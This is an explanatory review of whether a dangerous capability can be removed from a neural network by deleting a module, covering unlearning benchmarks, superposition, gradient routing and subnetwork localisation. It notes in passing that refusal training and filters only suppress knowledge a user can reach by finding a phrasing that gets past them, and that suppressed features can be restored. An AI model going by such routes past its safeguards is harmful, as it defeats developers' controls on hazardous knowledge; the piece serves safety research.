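# Can a capability be removed from a neural network by deleting one of its parts?

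## What it means to remove a capability without residue

Capability removal is the attempt to take a piece of knowledge or a skill, called the *target capability*, out of a neural network while the rest of the network keeps working as before. One way is to store the target capability in a single part of the network, so that a developer can remove it by deleting that part. Training text that teaches the target capability is *target data*, and all other training text is *general data*. The two are rarely easy to separate, which is a large part of why people disagree about whether a capability is really gone.

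### Networks, training and removable parts

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and repeats the same step many thousands of times. The network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program computes the loss, which is high when the network gave the correct tokens a low probability. The program then calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. These slopes are called gradients, and the program uses them to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't assign each subject its own set of weights, so sentences about viruses and sentences about cooking can both change weights all over the network. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*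 (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where one can find an entry and delete it.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two blocks each. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later "she". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both blocks add their output to a running sum, the residual stream, which runs from the bottom layer to the top. Because the contributions are added together, a program can leave one out and still compute the rest. In some transformers, mixture-of-experts layers replace the single MLP with several, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The router is trained to make choices that lower the loss, so an expert need not correspond to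 any subject that a person would recognise.

Developers first pretrain these models on an enormous body of text, which gives them most of their knowledge. They then fine-tune them on a smaller, chosen set, for example to make them follow instructions. Fine-tuning can change all the weights, or leave them frozen and train only a small addition, called an *adapter*. The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an existing weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000. Removing the adapter restores W exactly, including anything W already contained.

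An adapter is an example of a *module*, meaning any set of parameters that a developer can switch off or delete as a unit. The *base model* is the rest of the network. To *ablate* a module is to switch it off. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program multiplies a component's output by a gate of 1 or 0 before adding it to the residual stream. When the gate is 0, the component contributes nothing, but its weights stay in the file. *Excision* deletes the weights from the file as well. Both methods produce the same outputs, but anyone who has the file can reverse an ablation by setting the gate back to 1.

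Zeroing a component of an ordinary network can also mislead, because it may push the network's internal values outside the range they had in training. A fall in accuracy then reflects general disruption as well as the loss of the component's function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares zeroing a component with setting it to its average value or to its value on a different input, and finds the same broad pattern with all three methods. Disruption is less of a concern for a network that spent much of its training with the module off, because the remaining weights were also trained in that state.

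### What a removable capability would be for

Knowledge of viruses can help people make vaccines or weapons, so a researcher and an attacker might ask the same question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The wording does not show whether the user is a researcher or an attacker. An attacker can also split a plainly harmful request into a series of questions that look harmless. Wybitul proposes checking the user as well as the text, with an identity check for moderately risky topics and, for example, a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every query about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

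A removable module would let one model serve vetted users with the target capability and everyone else without it. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had already suggested serving two versions of a model. Approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, would get an unrestricted version, and the public would get one that had gone through *post-hoc unlearning*, a change to a finished model's weights that is meant to stop it from showing the target capability. Combining modules would take less training. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a single training run with four removable modules yields 16 possible configurations. A developer who publishes a model's weights could delete the modules first.

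Companies already sort users in this way without removing any capability from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the publicly available model and the one for vetted users as "sharing identical model weights". The two differ in their safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and partners.

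The two main kinds of such safeguards are refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and filters, often small models themselves, which screen inputs and outputs. Developers can adjust both more quickly than they could change anything that requires a new pretraining run. But neither takes the knowledge out of the weights, so a user who finds a phrasing that gets past them can reach it. Bogen and colleagues call this *suppression*, as opposed to *removal*, and warn against treating one as a substitute for the other.

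The most direct way to remove a capability is to filter the target data out of the training text before training the model. But a developer who wants N versions with different capabilities then has to train N models, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They propose removable modules as an approximation that takes less compute, and they judge the result by how closely it matches a filtered model.

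### Facts, skills and behaviours

"Capability" can mean at least three things, which may respond differently to removal. A fact is a piece of knowledge, such as which hosts a virus can infect. A skill is something a model can do across many cases, such as finding bugs in programs or planning long experiments. A behaviour is a tendency, such as refusing requests or using abusive language, and a model may lose the tendency but keep everything it needs to behave that way.

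A model can lack facts about a subject and still have the skill to read and apply them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text on biological threats. The models lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them, for example through a search tool. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a model may hold the facts but lack the reasoning ability to combine them into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

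Removal is also harder to define for skills. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define the removal of a behaviour or concept by comparison with a model trained without any of the examples that capture it. They concede that this makes sense only where such a set of examples exists, and give edge detection in images as a counterexample, since a network may learn it from many different kinds of training example. Planning and arithmetic are probably similar for language models, because text on nearly every subject contains traces of them. An experiment showing that a module holds the facts of virology is therefore weak evidence that a module could hold the ability to plan.

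### Two standards for what remains

*Residual capability* is the target capability that the base model still has after ablation. The amount depends on which of two references researchers compare it with. One is zero capability, which on a multiple-choice test means the score from guessing. The other is a *filtered reference model*, trained in the same way on the same general data but without the target data.

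The same removal can look like a partial failure or a near success, depending on the baseline. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-choice test of some hazardous subject, where guessing gives 25%. With the module off, it scores 45%, while a reference model trained without the target data scores 40%. Compared with guessing, the residual is 20 points, more than a third of the 55 points by which the original model beat chance. Compared with the reference model, it is 5 points, an eighth of the 40 points that the target data had added.

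The two results differ by 15 points, which is how far the filtered model scores above chance. Some of that may come from flaws in the test, or from target documents that the filter missed. The rest is *inferable knowledge*, which is target knowledge that a model can work out from general data alone. For example, a model that has learned ordinary biochemistry will answer some questions about toxins correctly without having seen a text on toxins.

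Inference of this kind can do more than fill small gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can put together a fact that no single training document states. Models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could define the function that linked them. They did this without examples in the prompt or written intermediate reasoning. The tasks are artificial and much simpler than a laboratory protocol, so the results show that models can make such inferences, but not how much hazardous knowledge they could rebuild this way.

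Leaving no residue therefore means deleting general knowledge as well. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a simple fact as "deeply" unlearned only if a given set of logical rules cannot derive it from the facts that remain. Suppose a developer deletes "Anna is Ben's grandmother" but keeps "Anna is Carl's mother" and "Carl is Ben's father". Anyone can infer the deleted fact from the other two, and the only way to prevent this is to delete one of them, though both may be harmless and useful. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact backward to find which supporting premises to remove. This is manageable for three facts about a family, but in virology the supporting premises include a good part of cell biology.

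The filtered reference avoids this, because it requires only that the base model be no better than a model that never had the target data. But somebody must decide what counts as target data. In an example from Triantafillou and colleagues, a developer removes two circles from a training set of shapes and leaves many others, and a retrained model still classifies the two missing circles correctly. They call removing the influence of particular examples *untraining*, and reserve *unlearning* for the case in which the reference model has seen no circles at all. Bogen and colleagues make a similar complaint about retrained models, which are commonly called the "gold standard". A developer who wants to remove Spiderman can delete every official image, but must then decide whether to delete photographs of people in Halloween costumes, or comic books in general.

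An incomplete filter makes a removal method look better than it is. If the reference in the example above had learned from documents the filter missed and scored 50%, the ablated model, at 45%, would score below it and seem to retain none of the capability.

The right standard depends on the decision. The filtered reference is the fairer test of a removal method, because no module can be expected to hold knowledge that the model can also learn from the general data. It isolates *leakage*, the target knowledge that was meant for the module but that training wrote into the base model. Distance from zero matters more when deciding whether the base model is safe to release, because inferable knowledge is as useful to an attacker as any other. Filtered reference models are also expensive, since each one needs its own pretraining run.

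### WMDP and the compute ratio

The four-choice test in the invented example resembles the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by Li and colleagues. To avoid publishing dangerous material, they wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. They describe a set of 4,157 questions, but the version now in use is smaller. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers usually report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, to check that the rest of the model still works.

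Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but they do not take a high score to show that it could complete a project. A small residual is also harder to distinguish from chance on a shorter test. If two models score 45% and 40% on the biology questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points (treating the two scores as independent), so the gap is probably real. On the chemistry questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the same gap could easily be chance.

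Small research models often do too badly on such tests for the scores to mean much, so some experiments measure loss on target text instead. Raw loss is hard to interpret, because a given difference may represent a little training in one domain and a great deal in another. Roland and colleagues convert it into a *compute ratio*. They train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each kind of text about 100 times during the run, and fit a curve to the results:

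L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

Here s is the number of training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Turning the curve around gives, for any loss, the step at which the baseline reached it. The compute ratio of a tested model is then

compute ratio = (step at which the baseline reached the tested model's loss) ÷ (step at which it reached its own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.0 on virology papers, with α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, while the ablated model has a loss of 2.3. The ratio is (2.0/2.3)^10, or about 0.25, so the ablated model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after about 25,000 steps. If α were 0.05, the same losses would give a ratio of only 0.06.

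A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the baseline, and values above 1 are possible. Roland and colleagues define ideal removal as 0, but a filtered model does not reach 0 either, because much of predicting a virology paper is predicting English prose, which models learn from general data. One therefore needs the filtered model's ratio to tell how much of a ratio of 0.25 is leakage, since 0.25 does not mean that the model has a quarter of the baseline's virology knowledge. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that loss strongly predicts performance on practical tasks but may not be a complete measure.

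## Why removal can leave part of a capability behind

Deleting a module removes everything stored in its weights, so any part of the target capability that survives must be in the base model. Some of it ends up there because networks use the same weights for many unrelated features, and some because specialised knowledge builds on general knowledge, which the base model is meant to keep.

### Superposition

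A layer's internal state at one position in a text is a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers often assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in German", corresponds to a direction in that space. If all the directions were at right angles, the network could read and change each feature independently, but it could represent only 4,096 features. *Superposition* is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

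Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. The networks had to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it, by computing

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + bias)

where W holds one direction per feature and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often each feature was absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

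This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at cos 72°, or about 0.31, on each of its neighbours. It registers at −0.81 on the other two, which the ReLU turns into zero. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing one more feature and the harm from these false signals. The harm is small for rare features, because two of them seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues also point out that language models store information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Most virology facts are presumably about as rare, which would make them good candidates for superposition.

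Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is also not inevitable, since a penalty on internal activity removed it from their toy networks. But the penalty also raised the loss, and they expect it would hurt a language model's performance substantially. The underlying argument is still general. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that when features far outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features.

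Overlap between features makes removal harder, because an edit that deletes one feature can also affect those that overlap with it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) tested this in a network that compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions. They put two features, A and B, in opposite directions and then removed B's direction. The network's ability to detect B fell to chance, but its average error on A more than doubled, from 0.020 to 0.046. The paper also proves that when two directions overlap only partly, a linear edit can delete B and keep A exactly, but it must then amplify some internal states by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions. That factor is 1.15 when ρ is 0.5 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

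A developer can avoid the damage by leaving the direction alone and training the output for B to stay near zero. In the same network, this did not change the error on A, and the B output again did no better than chance. But the network still contained the feature. When Samanta and colleagues reset one number, the bias on B's output, detection rose to 0.82, compared with 0.85 before the suppression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had frozen the weights that compress the input, so the network could hardly have lost the feature. The result shows that a feature can remain when its output is near zero, but not how often this happens after training.

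Similar overlaps probably connect subjects in language models. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two entities superposed if the internal states they produce align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and argues that an update aimed at one also shifts the other. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study the same kind of sharing in the weights, which they call "weight superposition".

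Training may favour overlap even where the network has room to store things separately. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, analyse a two-layer linear network that has to memorise one repeated sequence. The network could store the sequence in a direction that nothing else uses, which a developer could later delete without side effects, or spread the change over directions that already carry general knowledge. They prove, under fairly restrictive assumptions, that training does not reach the separate solution, because it settles on the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Roughly speaking, a change of 1 in a single new direction adds 1 to that sum, whereas changes of 0.1 in each of ten existing directions add only 0.1. In their experiments on a small language model, memorised stories were harder to remove without damage than memorised strings of random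 tokens, which fits this result.

The damage to general performance should depend on how similar the target data and the general data are. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) derives this for gradient-based forgetting. If the two sets of data are highly coherent, updates that forget one harm performance on the other; otherwise, some updates can forget one without this harm. Testing the role of the network itself is harder. According to *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method but kept the model fixed. That paper varies the model by changing how it is trained, though this may alter properties other than how much its representations overlap.

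### Shared prerequisites

A student has to know what a cell membrane is before they can understand how a virus enters a cell. If a network learns in a similar way, some of the knowledge it needs for the target capability comes from general data, and the base model will keep that knowledge after the module is deleted.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used an artificial task to show that learning one skill can depend on learning simpler ones. The network reads a string of ones and zeros and has to report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Four simple versions of the task each use 4 positions, and a composite version uses all 16. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and composite versions together, 27 learned the composite one. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite version alone learned it within two billion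 samples. The likely explanation is that a network can work out the four simple answers in one layer and combine them in the next, so it never has to find the 16-position rule from scratch.

Suppose the composite version is the target capability and the simple versions are general data. A module would then need to hold only the last step, in which the network combines four answers it already has. Deleting the module would make the network fail the composite test, but the base would keep everything else the skill requires, and anyone who supplied the last step would restore the whole skill. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and doubt that the effect is equally strong everywhere. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Virology seems closer to the composite case because it relies on many concepts from general biology.

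Michaud and colleagues also show that skills can overlap in a network without depending on each other. They trained networks on two composite skills with no component skills in common, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, removing as many as they could while brief retraining could still restore it. Often they could restore some of the second skill too. How much came back varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks the second skill was permanently lost. Whether two skills can be separated after ordinary training may therefore depend partly on chance.

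### A toy model of a base and a module

A simple invented example shows how training divides a capability between the base and a module. In this example, the base contributes w to the score that the network gives to the correct answer to a virology question, and the module contributes a. The score is w + a with the module on and w after the module is deleted.

On target data, the module is on, and the loss is lowest when w + a = 1. The training program always updates the module on these data, but it updates the base only with probability p. Ordinary training has p = 1, and p = 0 means that target data never change the base. (Masking gradients in this way is called *gradient routing*.) On general data, the module is off. The loss is then lowest when w = b, where b is the amount of target capability that general data require by themselves, and c is the strength of their pull. The set-up resembles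 that of Roland and colleagues, whose networks run a core on every batch and add a module for batches of target data. Averaged over many small steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

dw/dt = p(1 − w − a) − c(w − b)

da/dt = 1 − w − a

Take first the case in which general data have no bearing on the target output, so that c = 0, and let both numbers start at zero. The base then changes at exactly p times the rate of the module, which means that w = pa throughout. Training ends when w + a = 1. Putting pa in place of w gives a = 1/(1 + p), and therefore

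residual = w = p/(1 + p)

The module does not automatically take over the whole task, because the base and the module both respond to the same error and stop learning when it is gone. Without masking, the base ends up with half of the capability. Its share falls to a third at p = 0.5, about 9% at p = 0.1, and zero at p = 0.

If c is above zero, however, the residual eventually settles at b, whatever the value of p, and the module holds 1 − b. The module stops changing only when w + a = 1, which makes the first term in the base's equation zero. The remaining term, −c(w − b), is zero only when w = b. Until then, general data lower w a little, which makes the output on target data slightly too small, and the next target batch corrects the error. The module receives 1/(1 + p) of each correction, so the capability gradually moves from the base into the module.

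When c is small, w can take a long time to fall close to b, because the excess of w over b shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−ct/(1 + p)), where t is training time. With p = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 0.01, w first climbs to about a third within a few units of time. It is still 0.22 after 100 units and takes about 500 to fall to 0.11. Masking reduces the amount that leaks at the start and makes it decay faster, but doesn't change the end point here.

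If c is above zero, a filtered reference model also ends at b, so b is knowledge the model can infer, and any amount by which w exceeds b is leakage. If c is zero, a filtered model that starts at zero stays at zero, so all of p/(1 + p) is leakage.

When an adapter is trained on a frozen model, the base's contribution, w, keeps its initial value and the module learns the rest. If w starts at 0.7, the module's contribution, c, ends at 0.3, and removing the module leaves 0.7 of the capability. If the base already has the full capability (w = 1 and c = 0), the target data produce no error, so neither number changes, even if the base is trainable, and removing the module has no effect. Masking can direct new learning into the module, but it cannot move knowledge that the base already has. Moving knowledge out of a finished model requires something that reduces w, so that the module has to learn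 the difference.

### What the toy model leaves out

Contributions in a real network do not simply add up. A module may further transform results that the base has computed, so deleting it can leave a computation that is nearly complete or one that is useless without the last step. Even w is ambiguous, because with half of its original score the right answer may win every time or never, depending on how strong the wrong answers are. And w can be zero at the output while the information is still present further inside, as with Samanta and colleagues' suppressed feature.

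The toy model has no attention either. In a transformer, attention can carry information about a virus from one sentence to the next, and the weights that do this may learn something from target text. Roland and colleagues attach their modules to the MLP blocks, so deleting a module cannot remove anything the attention weights have learned.

Mislabelled data are easier to model. Suppose some target documents are wrongly marked as general and pull w toward 1 with strength m while the module is off. The base then settles at (cb + m)/(c + m) instead of b. If b is zero and m is a ninth of c, the residual is 10%, and further training will not remove it.

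The toy model also treats w as fixed once the module is gone, although other parts of a network may compensate for a missing component. It doesn't represent how quickly a capability can be relearned, either. Two base models with w = 0 look identical in it, but one may have all the prerequisites and recover the capability after a few examples, while the other has to start from scratch.

The toy model also assumes that the module is off whenever the network trains on general data, which may make removal look cleaner at p = 0 than it is. Ghosal and colleagues analyse full masking in a network where the module stays on for all data, but only the sequence to be isolated can change it. They prove, for a linear network, that deleting the module does not produce the network that would have resulted from never seeing that sequence. The base learns from the error of the whole network, which includes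 the module's output, so it adapts to the module's presence. Their lower bound on the difference is proportional to N(1 − γ)^N, where N is the number of steps since the module last changed and γ is the learning rate. They take this to mean that the base's dependence on the module grows with further training, as it did in their experiment, but the bound grows only until N reaches about 1/γ.

### How other training data can clear the base

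In the toy model, leakage decays by itself only if c is above zero. There is good reason to expect this for many facts. When a fact appears in only one source, training on that source reinforces it, but training on other documents changes the same shared weights. Changes that help with many sources accumulate, while those that help with only one tend to get overwritten. A module that is off for most other documents avoids this interference and keeps what it has learned.

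Ghosal and colleagues state this as a theorem for a simplified MLP layer. If the network takes one training step on a memorised sequence and then m steps on other sequences, the score of the memorised token falls by at least an amount proportional to the learning rate, to m, and to the similarity between the internal states for the memorised sequence and those for the others. Neurons that are active for only a fraction of the other sequences receive only that fraction of the interfering updates. This is the idea behind their *memorization sinks*, neurons that switch on only for particular sequences.

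Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extend the argument from sequences to whole sources. The neurons reserved for a source are subject to less interference than the shared neurons, so they fit its facts first. Once the model predicts a fact correctly, the training signal for that fact disappears and the shared neurons' partial copy of it decays. In the toy model, this is the stage at which 1 − w − a is close to zero but general data still pull w toward b. There is also an equivalent of b in their Wikipedia experiments. Some facts that they could find in only one article survived when they switched off that article's neurons, and a model retrained without the article also predicted these "inferred facts" correctly.

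Samanta and colleagues' small network gives separate evidence for the mechanism. In one experiment, they unfroze the weights that compress the input and trained only the 15 outputs other than B, so no loss acted on the B output. B's contribution to the internal state still weakened, because it interfered with the features that the network had to reconstruct. However, more flexible probes (small predictors trained to read a feature from the internal state) could still find traces of B.

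Dividing a network into parts may also reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues reason that superposition is useful because most neurons would otherwise be inactive most of the time. If a network runs a block of neurons only when the input involves that block's subject, as mixture-of-experts layers do, it can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. They therefore tentatively expect such models to have less superposition, but they did not test this on language models.

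The argument is weakest for rare facts that have little in common with other text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied sequences that the Pythia language models can recite word for word. For sequences that appear more than five times in the training data, updates from other data worked against the memory through most of training, so it probably survived because repetition kept renewing it. For memorised sequences that appear five times or fewer, updates from other data were on average nearly at right angles to the memory and had little effect on it.

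In the toy model, such a sequence has a c close to zero. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 sequences of each kind, and they had to simulate the updates because the Pythia checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state. Word-for-word recall is also different from usable knowledge. But if obscure technical facts behave the same way, general training will not remove them from the base, and how much remains will depend on how much the base learned from the target data.

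## Whether ordinary trained networks divide into separable parts

If ordinary training put each capability in its own part of the network, a developer could remove a capability by finding its part and deleting it. Researchers have looked for such parts in networks not trained to be modular, mostly between 2020 and 2024 and mostly in small networks. Their results are easy to misread because a part can be *sufficient* for a capability without being *necessary*. A part is sufficient if it produces the capability when the rest of the network lacks it, and necessary if the network loses the capability without it. To remove a capability by deletion, a developer needs a part that is necessary for that capability and for little else.

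### Searching for subnetworks with masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks in the normal way, froze the weights, and then trained a mask that multiplies each weight by 1 or 0. The training objective rewards accuracy on one task and penalizes keeping weights. The weights that remain form a subnetwork sufficient for the task. Inverting the mask deletes only that subnetwork, which tests whether it is necessary for the task.

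Csordás and colleagues trained networks to both add and multiply two-digit numbers (modulo 100) using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, a plain feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

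In another experiment, networks had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. They could have learned addition once and reused it, but they learned it separately for each sum. Deleting the weights for the first sum reduced the recurrent network's accuracy on that sum to 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, and left its accuracy on the second at about 100%. For the feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%. The deletion largely removed one sum with little effect on the other, but an evaluator who tested only the first sum would wrongly conclude that the network could no longer add. A language model might similarly hold separate copies of a skill for different languages or formats.

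Csordás and colleagues also looked at image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing the weights used only for one class greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on the others. The classifiers then tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds, so the features these classes shared had survived.

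These networks had more capacity than they needed. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a sequence of tasks and froze the weights each task used, the tasks shared few weights until the free weights ran out, and then began to share more. If superposition is common in language models, they are probably closer to the network with no free weights left.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to test whether a network splits a single task into steps. In one task, the network is given four images and has to pick the odd one out. Three show one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth breaks one of these two conditions. If the network checks the conditions separately, deleting the subnetwork for "inside" should make it miss violations of "inside" more often than violations of "touching".

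Lepori and colleagues generally found separable subnetworks in ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model that had to spot errors of grammatical agreement, but there were exceptions. In the ResNet-50 models that had to combine contact between shapes with the number of shapes, contact seemed to depend on a small subnetwork, while number was spread more widely. They also searched for subnetworks in networks with random weights, because masking can sometimes reveal a useful subnetwork even there. In three cases, including number, the trained networks did not differ significantly from the random ones. Starting from a pretrained model made the separation more consistent for language but not for images.

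The test is also too lenient to show that a capability has been removed. A network passes if the deletion hurts one step more than the other, even if the network can still perform the more affected step fairly well or has become worse at the other.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located subnetworks for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe or intend) in language models and ablated them. Two statistical methods for choosing the units agreed on only about half of them in one test and two thirds in another, but the effects of ablating the two selections were not credibly different. The paper suggests that only some of the selected units may matter. It also presents evidence that theory of mind is integrated with pragmatics (working out what a speaker means), so a subnetwork found with a test of one skill may also serve a related skill. The effects of ablation did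 not differ credibly between models of different sizes, so making a model larger does not seem to separate the skills.

### Clusters and experts

Other researchers have looked for modules in the wiring by dividing the neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide more cleanly than randomly initialised ones, and that training can encourage the division with little loss of accuracy. However, the distribution of weights alone can produce some of this apparent structure. In an experiment with random data, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that pruning (deleting weak connections) made a network divide more cleanly, but no more cleanly than a random network with the same distribution of weights.

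Clusters in a network's wiring also do not necessarily match anything a developer wants to remove. Csordás and colleagues object that finding clusters this way does not show what function each one performs, and that two tasks can use the same neuron through different weights.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, suggest a reason why ordinary networks look less modular than brains. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties on weights, so nothing favours placing related neurons together. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks. Golechha and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, added a loss that penalises connections between clusters. They report that the resulting networks learned different circuits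 that did not overlap and that used fewer components for a given computation. But nothing in this loss specifically favours grouping circuits by subject.

Mixture-of-experts models have separate blocks by design, but their experts do not reliably specialise by subject. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) reports that the model used its experts in very similar proportions on biology abstracts and philosophy papers. Muennighoff et al. (2024) found clearer specialisation, especially for computer code and scientific papers, in OLMoE, which has 64 smaller experts in each layer. Even in OLMoE, routing frequencies show only which experts process which text. An expert that processes much of the biology text may also process other text, and the remaining experts may store enough biological knowledge for the model to answer without it.

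### Skills added by fine-tuning

A skill that a model has only just acquired might be easier to locate, because one can compare the weights before and after. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. They then built a hybrid of the two models:

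hybrid weights = γ · (fine-tuned weights) + (1 − γ) · (pretrained weights)

Here γ is a list with a 1 or 0 for each weight. A short optimisation chose which weights to take from the fine-tuned model, at most 0.01% of them, or fewer than 8,500. With the larger training sets, the hybrids averaged 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, compared with 92% for the full fine-tuned models, and 80.9% on two-sentence tasks, compared with 84.3%. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse.

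The chosen regions were also fairly specific to their tasks. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together, the regions for different tasks barely overlapped, and transferring one region helped mainly with its own task and a few similar ones.

These results show that a tiny set of changes is enough to add the skill to the pretrained model. They do not show that reversing those changes would remove it from the fine-tuned model, where the other 99.99% of the weights have also changed and may support the skill on their own. The small region also does not contain the whole skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the chosen region to zero instead of their pretrained values, even regions covering 90% of the parameters failed without retraining. The small region probably relies on abilities the pretrained model already had, much like the last step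 in Michaud and colleagues' composite task.

The result also depends on the training method. Panigrahi and colleagues found no small region that worked well in a model fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, an optimiser widely used for language models. They did find such regions when they penalised the total change in the weights, and also when they trained on several tasks at once with AdamW and no penalty. They speculate that training on many tasks makes a network more likely to handle them in separate parts, but they did not test this at the scale of pretraining.

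### Memorised examples

Removing a memorised example is a narrower task than removing a skill. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data in which 10% of the images had a random wrong label. A network can learn these labels only by memorising them. For a sample of images, they repeatedly deleted the neuron that mattered most to the network's answer until the answer changed. On CIFAR-10, this took an average of 5.1 neurons for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Deleting the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on other images less than deleting those for a correctly labelled image.

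The neurons critical to the memories were scattered over many layers. In another test, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights, froze the others, and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, although the retraining had included none of them. The other layers therefore held enough information to restore those labels.

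A change in training can gather these memories in known places. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for particular images and switched them on only when those images came up, an idea that later led to memorization sinks. When they deleted all the reserved neurons from a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of wrong training labels that it reproduced fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%, but accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Most of the correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual, so it probably had to memorise them too. Deleting a module for memorised text might likewise remove some rare but harmless knowledge.

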